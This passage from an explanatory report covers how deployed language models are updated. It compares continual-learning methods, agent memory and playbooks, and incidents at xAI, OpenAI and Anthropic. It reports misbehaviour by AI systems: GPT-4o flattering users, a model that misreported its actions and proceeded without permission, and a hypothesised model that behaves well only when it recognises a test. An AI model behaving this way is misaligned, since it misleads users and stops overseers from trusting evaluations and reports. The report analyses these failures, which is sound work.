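ReCL also complicates privacy, because deleting the original records does not fully delete the information if a program can reconstruct training examples from the weights. A hospital that discarded patient records for legal reasons would need to check whether ReCL was reconstructing any of them.

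Results from one factory may not predict those from another. *InCLAD* (2026), a set of tests for systems that detect product defects, found that performance depended on the system, the remedy, and the order in which new products and conditions arrived. The tests do not include changes in inspection hardware or quality standards, though a factory is likely to see both over several years.

### Keeping chat and safety training

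After pretraining a chatbot, developers train it further to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. If they later continue pretraining the underlying model, they normally have to repeat these later stages. Öncel and colleagues tested whether a model would retain its newly learned facts through this repeated training. They gave the original and updated versions of two models the same fine-tuning on example conversations, then trained them on pairs of better and worse answers.

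The larger OLMo 2 model retained the facts well. After both stages, the updated version answered 54% of the news questions correctly, compared with 48% for the version without continued pretraining. Llama 3.1 scored 54% when the earlier update used a higher learning rate and 51% when it used a lower one, compared with 53% without any update. Repeating the chat training can therefore cancel a small gain in knowledge.

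A model also learns to behave safely in earlier training, so later training could weaken that behavior even if the new examples are harmless. For example, training a bank's chatbot to answer every customer fully might make it less likely to refuse dangerous requests. Good scores on general tests would not rule this out. Neither the thirteen tests of the updated models nor the tests in the reinforcement-learning study measured refusals of such requests.

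Repeating safety training after each round of continued pretraining should help, as should including examples of appropriate refusals in any later fine-tuning. Keeping the KL divergence small may also help, but Shenfeld and colleagues established their relationship for abilities such as reasoning and programming, and it may not hold for refusals. A developer should therefore rerun the original safety tests on every new version, even if its training data contained nothing about safety.

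## Eight update methods tested on the same changes

Researchers usually test one update method at a time, with their own data and measures, so it is hard to tell whether editing text would have handled a change as well as retraining. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods on the same kinds of change. The researchers ran nearly all the tests on Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model with eight billion parameters.

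GEPA and ACE edit text that the model reads before every question and leave its weights unchanged. SFT and SDFT retrain the model on supplied answers. GRPO and SDPO are forms of reinforcement learning. Cartridges and In-place TTT store information in a numerical form more compact than text.

| Method | What an update does |
|---|---|
| GEPA | A language model studies failed attempts and rewrites the prompt, and a program keeps the version that scores best |
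| ACE | A language model adds items of advice to a playbook or removes them |
| SFT (supervised fine-tuning) | Trains all the weights to imitate correct answers |
| SDFT | Does the same, but holds the model close to the answers of its previous version |
| GRPO | Has the model answer each question several times and makes the better answers more likely |
| SDPO | Trains the model to prefer its higher-scoring answers to its lower-scoring ones |
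| Cartridges | Compresses documents into a block of trained numbers that a frozen model reads |
| In-place TTT | Adjusts a few weights temporarily for each input, then resets them |

*GEPA* (2025), which introduced the first method, reports that the method beat GRPO by 6% on average across six tasks and needed up to 35 times fewer trial runs. These results measure how well a prompt can be fitted to a task. They don't show how performance on that task changes when the same prompt is later optimised for a second one.

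### Backward and forward transfer

To measure this, the researchers applied a series of updates and tested the model on every task after each one. Let R(i, j) be the accuracy on task j after update i, with R(0, j) for the original model, and let K be the number of tasks. Then

backward transfer = [1/(K − 1)] · Σ (R(K, k) − R(k, k)), for k from 1 to K − 1

forward transfer = [1/(K − 1)] · Σ (R(k − 1, k) − R(0, k)), for k from 2 to K

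Backward transfer compares the final score on each earlier task with the score right after the model learned it, so a negative value means forgetting. Forward transfer measures whether earlier updates helped with a task before the model trained on it. Here is an example with invented scores:

| | Tools | Finance | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50 | 30 | 60 |
| After training on tools | 70 | 32 | 58 |
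| After training on finance | 60 | 65 | 62 |
| After training on biology | 55 | 40 | 75 |

The tools score ends 15 points below its value after the first update, and the finance score ends 25 points below its value after the second, so backward transfer is (−15 − 25)/2 = −20. The finance score had risen from 30 to 32 before the model trained on finance, and the biology score from 60 to 62 before it trained on biology, so forward transfer is +2. A method that learns nothing has a backward transfer of zero, so backward transfer is only useful alongside the gains on each new task.

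### Unrelated tasks

In the first test, the model learned to call software tools, then to answer numerical questions about company finances, then to answer biology questions, with 500 training examples per stage. GEPA improved performance on the finance questions by almost 40% during the finance stage, but nearly all of this gain disappeared during the biology stage. ACE followed the same pattern a little less severely. Only SDFT finished at or above the original model's score on all three tasks. The two compression methods mostly stayed level or declined.

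GEPA's loss is less serious than the same loss in a retrained network, because the weights never changed. An operator who had saved the finance prompt could reload it for finance questions and recover the earlier performance. The experiment carried a single prompt through all three stages, which few companies would do with tasks this different. Some of the loss may also have come from formatting, since each task required a different answer format and a correct answer in the wrong format scored zero.

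### Changed and unchanged facts

The second test is closer to routine maintenance. The researchers compared four copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026. In each of three updates, the model learned from 500 facts that had changed since the previous copy. They then tested it on 50 changed facts and 50 that had stayed the same throughout. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is roughly the share of answers close enough to the correct one.

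| Method | Changed facts | Unchanged facts |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA | 0.18 on the first set, 0.24 on the third | Fell from 0.32 to 0.26 |
| SDFT | Little progress | Fell from about 0.30 to about 0.15 |
| GRPO | 0.016 above the original model on average, 0.062 above it on the second set | No matching decline |

GEPA scored highest of the eight methods on changed facts, but the model still got about three quarters of them wrong. The researchers count the 50 test facts separately from the 500 training facts. If the sets do not overlap, the training never covered the tested facts, which would help explain why every method did so poorly.

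The decline on unchanged facts shows how edited text can cause a kind of forgetting, even though the model's weights still held those facts. GEPA kept whatever wording scored best on changed facts. Its score included no unchanged facts, so there was no penalty for overwriting an instruction that the model also needed for other questions. For example, adding "the name you remember is probably out of date" would help with changed facts but make the model less likely to give correct answers about unchanged ones. A database row is safer because it affects only the questions for which the search program finds it. Including unchanged facts in GEPA's score should also help, much as replaying old data helps when developers retrain a model.

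Some of these results weakened when the researchers cleaned up the test. Many Wikipedia edits only reformat an entry or reorder a list, so some of the "changed" facts had not changed. The researchers removed these cases and gave partial credit for nearly correct answers. SDFT and SDPO then no longer damaged the model's knowledge of unchanged facts, but most methods, including SDFT, failed to teach it the changed ones. The exceptions were the two reinforcement-learning methods, which scored about 0.22 on the last set, compared with 0.17 for the original model.

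### Stock filings and web tasks

The third test asked whether a company's share price would rise or fall in the 30 days after it filed its annual report. The model trained on about 500 reports per year from 2015 to 2020, in order. The signal in any one report is weak, and the original model was right about half the time. GEPA, ACE and GRPO all got worse at predicting later years. GEPA's prompts filled with generic advice on financial analysis that did not carry over to the next year.

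SDFT's accuracy on later years rose to about 62%, which the researchers take as evidence that it accumulates weak signals. This evidence is weak because the data end in 2020 and the last figure comes from a single year with 50 test reports. An accuracy of 62% means 31 correct predictions, and tossing a coin would do at least that well about 6% of the time.

In the last test, an agent carried out chains of actions in a working copy of an email program, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. Software checked the program's state after each step. An ACE playbook raised Qwen3-32B's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on successful attempts by stronger agents raised its success rate on such chains from zero to 40.0%. The two results are hard to compare because Qwen3-32B is the larger model. Part of the playbook's gain may also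 come from practice on the test chains, because the researchers didn't set aside separate chains for testing when they built it. Both approaches nearly always failed on ten-step chains.

The researchers conclude that editing prompts is not enough for most kinds of change. That may be right for skills, but none of the eight methods could search a database, which is the usual way to keep a deployed model's facts current. The tests also mainly used one small model with its reasoning mode turned off, and no sequence had more than six updates. The researchers warn against treating the results as a ranking.

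### Adding to a playbook instead of rewriting it

Playbooks have a longer record of repeated edits. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) designed ACE to avoid what they call context collapse. They observed it in Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier system in which a language model rewrites all the advice at each update. In one run on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps, the advice had grown to 18,282 tokens and the agent succeeded on 66.7% of tasks. At the next update, the model condensed the advice to 122 tokens, and success fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had achieved with no advice.

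ACE updates its playbook in three steps. The agent attempts a task and notes which items of advice helped or misled it. A language model then extracts lessons from the attempt, and a further call to the model turns them into short new items. Each item has an identifying number and a count of how often it seemed helpful or harmful. Ordinary software adds the items to the playbook and merges near-duplicates, so one update cannot erase the rest. ACE averaged 70.3 on two measures of success in AppWorld's standard tasks, compared with 56.9 without itemised updates and 53.3 for the agent with no playbook.

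ACE needs reliable feedback to write good items. On a test of labelling financial documents, the model scored 70.7% without a playbook and 78.3% with one. It scored 76.1% when Zhang, Hu and colleagues deliberately supplied harmful lessons at every fifth update, and 66.7% when they did so at every update. The score also fell below 70.7% without deliberately harmful lessons, to 67.3%, when ACE learned during use without access to correct answers.

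### Notes that get worse with more updates

Longer tests suggest that an agent's notes often improve its work for a while and then start to harm it. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent solve visual puzzles while keeping notes that it could freely inspect, revise and delete. The table shows the agent's accuracy with four different models.

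| Model | Without notes | Best with notes | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Only Claude Sonnet 5 still did better with its notes at the end than without them.

In another test, GPT-5.4 revised its notes after each of 19 puzzles that it had already solved without notes, and it was given the correct solutions every time. After ten rounds, it solved about 53% of the same puzzles. This probably exaggerates the damage, because the researchers had picked puzzles the model had solved. On a wider set of 33 puzzles, over ten repetitions, average accuracy fell from 58.5% without notes to 38.5%.

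Catastrophic forgetting cannot explain this, since the weights were frozen and the puzzles stayed the same. When GPT-5.4 wrote notes on all 19 puzzles at once, it continued to solve every one. The damage came from repeated rewriting, in which rules lost the conditions that limited them and lessons from different kinds of puzzle ran together. Zhang, Lin and colleagues then restricted what the model could do at each update:

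| What the model could do | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing notes | 43.2% |
| Only add notes | 50.0% |
| Add and delete notes, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Only add notes, without seeing earlier ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the original records and write no notes | 76.6% |

Allowing deletion raised accuracy by 14 points over adding alone, but no way of writing notes worked as well as keeping the records themselves. Ripple-down rules also keep the original cases, but an agent's records can grow without limit.

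### Old facts in an agent's memory

Agents also store facts, usually as free text, which makes it harder to find and replace an old version. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) used 892 facts that had changed over time, such as which team an athlete plays for. The test questions asked for the current value, and ordinary search ranked an outdated entry first for 53% of them. Putting the newer of the top two results first raised the share of questions with a current entry on top from 46% to 93%. But the outdated entry nearly always remained among the top five, and one of the two models that read the results answered less accurately after the reordering.

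Overwriting the old entry avoids this contradiction if the system recognises that two entries describe the same fact. When every entry gave the subject's full name, a simple name match put a current entry on top 97% of the time. This fell to 17% when later entries used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard. Matching parts of names instead reached 71%.

Some facts go out of date without anyone saying so. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who cycles to work and months later mentions a broken leg. An assistant should then stop recommending the bicycle. Across 400 such scenarios, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave acceptable answers 55.2% of the time. In the simpler scenarios, it recognised 92% of the outdated facts when asked about them directly, but only 30% when the question was worded as if the old fact were still true.

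Most of the memory systems that Chao and colleagues tested scored below 10%. LightMem, the best of the existing systems, retrieved the old entry in about 60% of cases when new information arrived, but judged that only 3.3% of those entries needed updating. Chao and colleagues built a system that reviews related entries whenever new information arrives and marks them as current, outdated or uncertain. It raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%. They designed both the test and the system, and GPT-4o-mini is an old model, but the gain is large enough to suggest that reviewing related entries when new information arrives is worthwhile.

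### Mistaken advice

A playbook can also contain advice that was never right, or that was right only for the task that prompted it. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) reports that many lessons written after a single task improved performance on similar tasks but worsened it on neighbouring ones. Narrowing when a lesson applied could often keep the benefit and reduce the harm.

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* that ACE can produce very different playbooks when it is given the same tasks in a different order. In one setting, an agent succeeded on 78.4% of AppWorld tasks without a playbook. With playbooks from three runs of ACE, it scored 82.5%, 58.9% and 30.0%. In another setting, a playbook lowered the score by 69.6 points.

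One harmful rule required the agent to always give an answer when it finished a task. Many tasks required no answer. The agent wrongly gave one in 69.0% of these tasks with this and similar rules in its prompt, compared with 37.5% without them. ACE had marked the rule as helpful 123 times and never as harmful. It based these marks on runs in which the agent followed the rule, without comparing them with runs that lacked it. Pruning playbooks according to such marks left them harmful in three of the four settings where they had been harmful before pruning.

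Pham and colleagues instead measured the effect of the advice with a randomised experiment. They divided each playbook into eight groups of related items and included each group in a practice task with a probability of one half. For each group,

effect = average success with the group − average success without it

The variance of this estimate is about 4σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of success on a task and n is the number of practice runs. If the agent succeeds half the time, σ² is 0.25, so 400 runs give a standard error of about five percentage points. A single item rarely has an effect that large, so they tested items in groups. They kept the groups that helped, then used fresh practice tasks to choose among the pruned playbooks, the full playbooks and no playbook.

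Across 19 settings, this procedure averaged 66.9% success, against 55.5% with whole playbooks and 54.1% with none. Most of the gain came from the final choice, since picking the best whole playbook or none averaged 66.4%. Pruning mattered more after ACE had run longer. In one such setting, the whole playbooks averaged 46.6%, compared with 78.4% without a playbook and 84.9% with the pruned version. An operator needs realistic practice tasks and a way to score them, which a bank may have for routine customer requests but not for rare kinds of fraud.

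Deleting a bad rule may not get rid of the error. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, point out that an agent that follows a bad rule leaves records of doing so and may later derive the same rule from them. Their evidence for this loop is indirect. They propose keeping the records, writing fresh advice for each task and discarding it afterwards. This method did best in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, and beat storing only the rules in all nine. But it makes review harder, because there is no standing set of advice for a person to approve.

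### Checking advice against its source

A less drastic option is to keep the advice and link each item to the record it came from. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) reports that such links improved results on five benchmarks and caused fewer failures on tasks the agent could otherwise do. However, the agent has to follow the link, and the linked advice can still be wrong.

*When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether agents check if their memories are out of date. Each agent inherited six short memories and could check the sources of two before making a business decision. One memory warned against repeating a discount that had lost customers, but a newer record had withdrawn the warning. The six models, which included Claude Opus 5 and versions of GPT-5.6, checked this memory in about one case in five and followed the outdated warning in 77.3% of cases.

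When Nakayashiki replaced one of the two checks with a check of the right memory, correct decisions rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. An operator would not normally know which memory to check, but in a related test, a general instruction to prioritise memories that limited an action the agents were considering raised correct decisions by 89.3 percentage points. Agents that could check four of the six memories usually found the outdated warning without this instruction. An agent with a playbook of hundreds of items is in a much worse position, since it can check only a small fraction of them before each task.

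## Changing a chatbot by instructions or by training

A company that runs a public chatbot can change the model's behaviour by training it further or by editing its system prompt, the instructions that the software places before every conversation. The company can edit the prompt in minutes. In 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok misbehaved twice after changes to its instructions, and OpenAI's ChatGPT misbehaved after a change to its weights. Both companies published explanations, so readers can compare how each kind of update failed and how quickly each company fixed it.

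### Grok in May 2025

Grok replies to users of the social network X when they mention it in a post. On 14 May 2025 it began inserting a conspiracy theory about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated answers. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics. The behaviour lasted a few hours.

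xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published an explanation on Thursday night. According to the statement, which Gizmodo quotes, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 on Wednesday morning, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Who did it remained a mystery. xAI went back to the earlier prompt, as The Decoder (2025) reports.

xAI already had a review process for such edits, and whoever made this one got round it, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The company promised to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, to publish its prompts so that outsiders could comment on every change, and to have a team watch for bad answers around the clock.

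xAI had already had a warning in February, when users discovered an instruction telling Grok to avoid sources that named Musk or Donald Trump as significant spreaders of misinformation, as VentureBeat reported. In a post reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, Igor Babuschkin of xAI said that an employee had added the instruction without asking anyone. Users could identify it because it was written in plain English, but finding it did not stop someone from making another unapproved edit in May.

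### Old instructions return in July

On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, xAI had updated some of the software that prepares Grok's input. The update activated deprecated code (code marked for retirement), which added old instructions to the prompt. Staff noticed the bad replies the next morning. They tested the instructions in different combinations to find the ones responsible, and switched off Grok's replies about 16 hours after the update.

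xAI blamed three lines. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in its reply. The third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging. The last two sound harmless, and in most conversations they probably were. In a thread full of hate speech, however, an engaging reply in the same tone is more hate speech. As with the patches in XCON, a reviewer who read each line alone might well have approved it.

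xAI's account leaves some doubt about the cause. The old code was not the only recent change, because xAI had also edited the public prompt over the weekend of 4 July. PolitiFact reports that the new version told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Engadget also notes that some of the Nazi references came without prompting, which fits less easily with an explanation based on echoing users. xAI's experiments may have ruled the weekend edit out, but nobody outside the company could repeat them.

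Willison searched the history of xAI's published prompts but could not find the line about offending people. xAI published its prompts by hand, so the public copy could differ from the text Grok received. Willison recommended publishing each prompt automatically when it goes into use.

xAI removed the old code and published its explanation late on Friday 11 July, but removing the lines did not undo everything they had caused. A few days later, users found that the new Grok 4 model, when asked for its surname, searched the web and came across the "MechaHitler" meme. When asked for its opinion, it sometimes searched for Musk's. xAI edited the instructions again and published the changes, which Willison (2025) describes. One new line told Grok to rely on its own analysis.

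On 12 July Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to correct Grok's politics through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (quoted in Maginative, 2025). He expected the next model to be better. It is plausible that a few sentences cannot reliably override tendencies that a model learned from a huge amount of text, though Musk's post is not careful evidence for this.

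### GPT-4o becomes a flatterer

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

OpenAI trains its chatbots partly by reinforcement learning, using a score that combines several reward signals, such as whether a response is correct, safe and helpful. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI had tested many such adjustments separately, and each had seemed beneficial. Its early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

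An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If w is the weight on the ratings, then

score = (1 − w) × main signal + w × ratings

At w = 0.15, the honest answer scores higher than the flattering one, 0.67 to about 0.65. If a second adjustment with a similar bias raises w to 0.3, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.69 to 0.64. Each adjustment would pass a test on its own, but together they reverse what the model learns.

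OpenAI's automated tests of the finished model generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody specifically reported flattery. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for flattery. OpenAI trusted the users' reaction over the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was a poor check for flattery because the update had trained the model partly on users' approval, and the trial measured that approval again.

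By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, as a stopgap, it added instructions to the system prompt. It could apply these everywhere at once, and they quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous weights, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

### How quickly the companies recovered

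| | Grok, May | Grok, July | GPT-4o, April |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | Instructions | Instructions, through old code | Weights |
| Detection | Same day | The next morning | About three days after release began |
| Cause | One edit to the prompt | Three lines of instructions | Probably several training changes together |
| First remedy | Return to the old prompt | Shutdown of replies after 16 hours | New instructions on the fourth day |
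| Full reversal | Same day | Removal of the old code by 11 July | Old weights back after about five days |
| Full public explanation | The next day | Four days after the update | Eight days after release began |

Editing looks much faster in the table mostly because the problems it addressed were detected sooner. A reply about genocide obviously doesn't answer a question about baseball, whereas flattery is harder to recognise and many people enjoy it. OpenAI needed only about a day to restore the old weights once it had decided to do so. xAI contained the July problem within hours of noticing it, but it did so by switching off Grok's replies, which a company can do whatever the cause.

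Readable instructions made the cause easier to find. xAI could remove one line, run the same posts again and compare the replies. To run a similar test on GPT-4o, OpenAI would have had to retrain the model without the user ratings, then without each of the other changes. A week after the release, it could still say only that each change "may have played a part". xAI could also delete the bad lines and keep everything else, whereas OpenAI had to give up the whole update, including any improvements in memory and fresher data. OpenAI's first and shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and describes planned changes to the training method, which would take effect only in a later model.

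The companies' procedures explain most of the rest. In May someone bypassed xAI's review process, and in July nobody noticed old instructions re-entering the prompt. OpenAI could roll back only because it had kept a working copy of the earlier weights. It had chosen to release the model despite a warning from its testers. Three incidents at two companies cannot show which kind of update is safer overall, especially since both companies wrote their own accounts.

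### Similar failures in 2026

An instruction caused a much subtler problem at Anthropic in April 2026. Its programming assistant, Claude Code, had become too wordy, so the company added a line to its prompt limiting final answers to 100 words, unless a task needed more, and text between actions to 25 words. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that the line passed several weeks of internal tests before its release on 16 April. After complaints about quality, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. One test showed that the line limiting length had lowered performance by 3%, and Anthropic withdrew it on 20 April.

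A loss this small is difficult to detect. Suppose a model completes 70% of programming tasks and a new instruction lowers this to 67%. Reading the instruction would not reveal the loss, and a test could miss it too. With 500 tasks in each of two separate runs, the difference between the scores has a standard error of about 2.9 points, so chance alone could easily produce or hide a three-point drop. The drop would equal twice the standard error with about 1,900 tasks per run, or with fewer if both versions were given the same tasks.

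Two other changes made the investigation harder. In March, Anthropic had reduced the amount of reasoning that Claude Code did by default, and a bug had made it repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning. Human and automated code reviews missed the bug, and engineers took more than a week to find it. Each change affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like a general decline. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests for each model whenever it edits the system prompt, and it has built tools to make such edits easier to review.

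OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models picked up, through training, a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175%. OpenAI did not find the cause until after it had released GPT-5.4 several months later. It traced the habit to the reward signal for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which had favoured responses with such creatures in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked.

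Responses written in the Nerdy personality made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so they mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did. The habit still spread beyond that personality, because training for it also changed how the model wrote without it. OpenAI then reused some of the model's responses as training examples, which strengthened the habit.

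OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often. But the next model, GPT-5.5, mentioned them more, even though it never offered that personality. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause, so the company again used an instruction as a stopgap. Willison (2026) quotes the instruction for Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, which begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons". Anyone can read and delete this line, and OpenAI published a command for doing so. The model then mentions goblins again, because the habit is still in its weights.

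In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had become worse in two respects. It was not always honest about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead with a task without asking permission. After the GPT-4o failure, OpenAI had admitted that it used its deception tests mainly to track progress, and had promised to let such problems block a release. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that it kept this promise at least once.

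Readable instructions can also go uncorrected, because critics can point to the sentences they object to but only the company can change them. In January 2026, Grok was producing sexualised images of women and children. The public copy of its safety instructions prohibited child sexual abuse material but also directed it to assume good intent and not to treat "teenage" or "girl" as necessarily meaning underage. Nobody had updated that copy for two months when Ars Technica published *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"*. According to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026), X took nearly a week to respond officially, then blamed users and announced no fix.

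### When a safety evaluation expires

All these models had fixed weights between updates. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (January 2026) argues that if a model's weights changed while people were using it, the results of tests done before release would soon describe a version that no longer existed.

In the essay's example, a programming assistant refuses to write malicious software when it is released. Some users object that they are security professionals, and many of them are telling the truth. If the assistant learns from whatever satisfies users, it gradually learns to give in when people object. After six months, it may comply with requests that it refused in the original test, even though no one has attacked it. Repeating the test more often may not solve this, because the assistant could also learn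 from the tests and become more careful only when it recognises one.

The essay also argues that changes to a knowledge base are easier to reverse than changes to a model's weights. Developers can delete a harmful document that the system retrieves, but they have no reliable way to remove a harmful pattern that the weights have absorbed. Learning during use could also weaken the model's safety training.

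Grok shows that the first part of this argument is too narrow. In July, a few sentences added to its instructions changed its behaviour overnight, with no change to its weights. Earlier tests of its replies were out of date by the morning. An evaluation applies to a particular combination of weights, instructions, surrounding software and sources that the model consults, and changing any of these can make the evaluation out of date. Medical regulators face a similar problem when a device's surroundings change but its software does not.

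This also affects the remedies that the essay suggests. One is to limit how far a model may drift from the version that evaluators tested, with a new evaluation if it exceeds the limit. Grok's drift in July would have been zero if measured by its weights, so the limit would need to apply to behaviour, measured on a fixed set of requests under the live instructions. The model should also be compared with the tested version rather than the previous day's, because small, acceptable daily changes could add up until it bore little resemblance to the original.

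Another suggestion is to identify the parts of a network that produce refusals and check that they remain intact after each update. This could reveal damage before it affects behaviour, but the tools for tracking such parts through training do not yet exist. Checking only the weights would also have missed Grok's problem. Requiring developers to log what a model learns would be useful sooner, and the log should also record every change to the instructions, including text that other software adds.

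The second part of the argument is stronger. xAI stopped the July behaviour by deleting the old instructions, while OpenAI could not remove the goblins by withdrawing the Nerdy personality. However, developers can reliably remove a harmful pattern by restoring weights from before the model learned it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. That worked well because OpenAI noticed the problem within days and lost only one update. If a model learned continuously and picked up a harmful habit over six months, restoring the old weights would also erase six months of useful learning. Deleting instructions has limits too, because a model can still find evidence of its old behaviour on the web, as Grok 4 did with the "MechaHitler" posts.

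The Oxford essay says that leading models do not yet learn this way on a large scale, so its main scenario is still a prediction. The incidents with Grok and Claude Code are a reason to apply its advice about expiring evaluations to instructions now.

### Moderation policies written as text

Companies face the same choice between instructions and training when they decide which posts or chatbot messages to block. They usually use a classifier, a small model that sorts content into categories such as "allowed" and "hateful". People label thousands of examples according to a written policy, and the classifier is trained on the labels but not on the policy itself. If the company changes the policy, it has to label examples again and retrain the classifier.

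OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models as an alternative. They read the policy along with each piece of content, reason about how it applies, and give a verdict. A gaming forum could write a policy on posts about cheating, try it on some old posts and reword it the same afternoon. OpenAI built a similar system, Safety Reasoner, for its own use. The company says it often launches products with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks.

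OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports three tests. In the first, a model read several policies at once and received credit for an item only if it was right about all of them. The other two use F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged items that really break the policy) with recall R (the share of violations that the model flags):

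F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

| Model | Right on every policy | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard, larger version | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller version | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss, larger version, without the extra training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

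The models are more accurate on individual policies than the first column suggests. If there were ten policies and errors on each were independent, a model that got all ten right in 46% of cases would be right about 93% of the time on each. Ten is only an illustration, since OpenAI doesn't state the number of policies. The last row shows that extra training raised the larger model's score by almost 14 points. A company can therefore change the policy without retraining, but the model's skill at applying policies still comes from its weights.

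The table includes no conventional trained classifiers. OpenAI, which released gpt-oss-safeguard, gives no figures comparing it with one, but says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, particularly on complex risks. For a stable policy with plenty of examples, training a classifier is probably still the better choice. A model that reads the policy has the advantage when the rules change often, or when there are few examples of a new kind of harm to learn from.

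It also takes more computing. In some recent launches, OpenAI used up to 16% of its total computing for safety reasoning. To limit the computing and delay, it first runs small trained classifiers over everything and sends only the content they select to Safety Reasoner. This brings back some of the need for retraining. Suppose a forum bans a new kind of scam, and 2,000 posts break the rule. If the first classifier was not trained on such scams and passes on only 60% of them, the second model can catch at most 1,200, however well the forum words its policy.

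The written reasoning can help a moderator understand why the model blocked a post, but OpenAI warns that it can contain invented material, including language that does not match the policy the model received. A moderator should therefore check the verdict against the policy. They should also test each policy revision on posts with known answers, since a new sentence could change the verdict on posts it was not meant to affect.

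OpenAI has since begun to distribute policies separately from the model. In March 2026, it released a set of policies for protecting teenagers, written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard, in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*. A developer who disagrees with one of them can rewrite it, which would be impossible with a classifier that had learned the same policy from labelled examples.
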